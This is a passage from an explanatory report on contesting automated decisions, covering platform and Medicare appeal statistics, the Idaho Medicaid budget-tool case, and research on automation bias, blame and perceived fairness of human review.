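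Few users go on to an independent body. The tally recorded only 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, and the platforms lost 85.5% of those decided. Many of these losses may be defaults, in which the platform didn't send the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of them, it decided for the user without a review because the platform hadn't sent the content. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Its decisions aren't binding, so a user can win and still not get their account back, and platforms don't consistently tell the centre whether they have carried out its decisions.

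People who don't appeal aren't necessarily satisfied. YouTube suspended 1.5 million users in the half-year for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which may discourage others from complaining. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made binding Meta's promise to simplify its procedures for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting tool. In a test by the organisation HateAid, cited in Arimont's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), 24% of internal complaints succeeded in 2024 and only 7.2% in 2025.

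### What a reversal rate leaves open

The share of appealed refusals that are reversed isn't a reliable measure of how often an insurer's refusals are wrong, because patients appeal only a small share of them, and a doctor is more likely to appeal when the case is strong and the patient can't do without the treatment. A lawsuit filed in 2023 against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth, is wrong more than 90% of the time, on the grounds that insurers or judges reverse more than 90% of the refusals that patients appeal. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the program to make coverage decisions.

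The 2024 reversal rate is a poor guide to how many of the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong. People appealed 11.5% of refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every refusal the insurers upheld was right, the known mistakes make up 9.3% of all refusals. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 9.3%, if the 88.5% that nobody appealed were all right, to 97.8%, if they were all wrong.

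To narrow this range, someone has to check refusals that nobody appealed. For its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General had experts examine a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed refusals, so using the reversal rate as the error rate would have overstated errors by a factor of about six.

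Patients appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019, and insurers reversed about 6% of all refusals as a result. If the sampled week was typical, appeals corrected fewer than half of the wrongful refusals.

The number of decisions reversed on appeal can still show the minimum number of mistakes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, gives the example of a platform that removes a million posts and promises to be wrong about no more than 3% of them, or 30,000. If it later reverses 47,000 removals, it has broken its promise, regardless of which users appealed. This conclusion would fail only if more than 36.2% of the reversals were made for reasons other than a mistake by the platform, such as new evidence from the user. KFF notes that some insurers may have reversed refusals because the first request lacked a document.

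A fall in this minimum does not by itself show that decisions have improved, because a platform could lower its count of reversals by rejecting more appeals. Agarwal and colleagues also require each reversal to be counted with the decisions from the period when the original decision was made, and they treat each model version separately. If a bank updates its model in May and in June reverses a refusal made in March, that reversal is evidence about the March version. A bank that counts all of June's reversals together may attribute the old model's mistakes to the new one.

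### The Idaho budget tool

Some people do appeal but can't find out what to argue. Idaho's Medicaid programme, which is public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. The state sets each person a yearly budget. An assessor recorded what the person could and couldn't do, and a formula called the budget tool calculated the budget from the answers. The state had derived the formula from earlier records by statistical regression. In 2011, many people's budgets fell, although they said they needed as much help as before.

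The letters stated the new amount but didn't explain why it had fallen. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked how the tool worked, the state called the formula a trade secret. A man whose budget had been cut could argue that the money wouldn't pay for his carers, but he couldn't tell whether the assessor had entered a wrong answer or which answer had reduced his budget.

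The lawyers sued in 2012, and the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action for about 4,000 people. The court made the state disclose the formula and blocked the cuts while the case continued. In 2016 it ruled that the state had violated the constitutional right to due process, because the notices were inadequate and the tool was too unreliable to set budgets. According to the ACLU's Richard Eppink, the state had built the formula after discarding about two thirds of its records because they contained errors or made no sense. In a settlement, the state agreed to develop a replacement and to involve the participants.

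Better letters would have helped individuals correct wrong answers, but they couldn't have repaired a formula built on bad data. That took a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected, and most people who lose a benefit don't have a legal team. At a workshop described in Lawfare, a woman with severe physical disabilities explained how difficult it was to challenge the Idaho agency after it automated its assessments.

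The budget tool didn't learn, so the lawyers could examine the same formula that had produced the cuts. An adaptive system might have changed before they examined it. In the full report that Lawfare announced, the workshop's organisers recommend version control and a record of the model's parameters, so that government agencies can reproduce past decisions.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Many laws rely on a human reviewer to catch a system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look safe. He would require agencies to show that their planned oversight works before they adopt a system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy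 authority for EU institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. It also describes many common assumptions about human monitoring as too optimistic, but it is a guide and reports no experiment of its own.

Medical experiments support doubts about human review. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, since the comparison wasn't with radiologists working alone.

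In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also showed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

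Training may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. The half who saw language model advice with errors planted in three of six cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

Other results are less bleak. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less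 likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, which may be why they did better than the radiologists.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone. But on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding a human reviewer to an accurate system can therefore make its decisions worse.

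In nearly all these studies, people saw a machine's output without hearing anyone argue against it. A reviewer who hears an appeal has an objection to consider and often a new document. The reversal rates in Medicare Advantage show that such reviewers do change decisions, at least where an independent reviewer may check their work. The evidence against human review is therefore stronger for an employee who signs off every refusal than for one who reads an appeal, such as the parcel driver's letter about the courier company.

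People may be unable to check every decision made by an AI agent that acts continuously. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers a research leader's mail, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves every reply, the agent saves her little work, but if she reads only summaries, she may miss a breach of confidence. The paper suggests that she set rules beforehand, including when the agent must ask her, then inspect its logs and revise the rules. The proposal is philosophical, and the paper doesn't test whether people write such rules well.

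### Whether the nearest person gets the blame

A reviewer who misses a mistake may also take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A person who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, stalled the plane. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

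A later case fits her description only in part. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, so she had some control over what happened. Accident investigators also criticised Uber's safety practices and its supervision of its drivers, but no court punished the company for these failings.

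Elish chose her cases to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Experiments give the idea mixed support. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) reports how people assigned blame for imaginary crashes in which a person and a car shared control. When only one had made a mistake, people mainly blamed that one, but when both had, they blamed the car less. This supports Elish's claim that people are too lenient towards the machine. But these drivers had made a mistake, whereas Elish is concerned with people who could hardly have prevented the harm.

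An AI's involvement can also reduce the blame placed on a person. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had people chat using replies suggested by AI. When a conversation went badly, participants put some of the responsibility on the AI and less on the other person.

People can also blame those further from the decision. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants, who blamed designers and users more when a system was unfair or did more harm. By contrast, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman and colleagues, 2023) found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. They were also less inclined to hold the company liable, so the company benefits even if there is no employee to blame.

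The moral crumple zone is a danger in some arrangements, but people don't always assign blame that way. These experiments mostly used short invented stories, whereas in practice employers and prosecutors decide who suffers the consequences. The parcel driver's bank could reduce the danger by recording how much time each reviewer had and what information was on the screen. If a reviewer had only three minutes and saw only a score, the record would be evidence that responsibility lies with the managers who designed the review.

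### Whether a chance to appeal makes decisions seem fairer

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*. Participants in an online experiment faced an unfavourable content moderation decision, and some had no way to appeal. Compared with having no appeal, none of the forms made the decision seem fairer, made the system seem more accountable or trustworthy, or gave people a greater feeling of control. Many participants used their appeals to object to automated moderation itself, which reversing a single decision would not have resolved.

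*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023), the crowdsourced study mentioned earlier, showed 267 people an imaginary loan application and varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the system, and whether the applicant could contest the result. The chance to appeal did make decisions seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed, but the study found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

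The two experiments used different settings and measures, so they don't contradict each other outright. People may also expect less from a social media company than from a lender. *What's the Appeal?* by Lyons and colleagues (2022) suggests why human oversight had no visible effect in the loan study. When people chose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision, they preferred a quick human review that they could take part in. Having someone monitor the system in the background doesn't give them such a review. None of these experiments measured whether appeals made the decisions more accurate.

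### Systems that changed during the study

Almost none of this research observed people while a system was changing. The Idaho formula was fixed, and the experiments on reviewers, blame and fairness used fixed advice or invented cases. At the child welfare hotline, faulty inputs changed the scores, but the model didn't learn. Insurers and platforms presumably updated their software during the periods their figures cover, but the published totals don't separate versions. The exception is Bansal's 2019 experiment, described earlier, in which an update made people worse at working with a model they had learned to use.

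The findings about reviewers probably apply to adaptive systems too, and the problem may be worse there. If radiologists accept wrong suggestions from a system whose behaviour stays the same, there is little reason to expect a loan officer to do better just after a system is updated. The hotline result applies less well, because its staff may have noticed wrong scores partly by knowing what normal scores looked like, and a system that changes gradually could alter their idea of normal.

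Reversal rates can be calculated the same way for systems that learn, provided that each reversal is matched to the version that made the decision. The results on blame and fairness are harder to extend to these systems. None of those experiments told participants that a machine had learned its behaviour after release, which might lead people to excuse the company, or that the model had changed before the appeal, which might lead them to distrust the appeal.

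A bank could fill part of the gap itself. It could plant some refusals it knows to be wrong among its reviewers' files before an update, and again a week after it. If the reviewers caught eight out of ten before the update but four out of ten after it, the bank would know they needed time to learn the new version before applicants relied on them.
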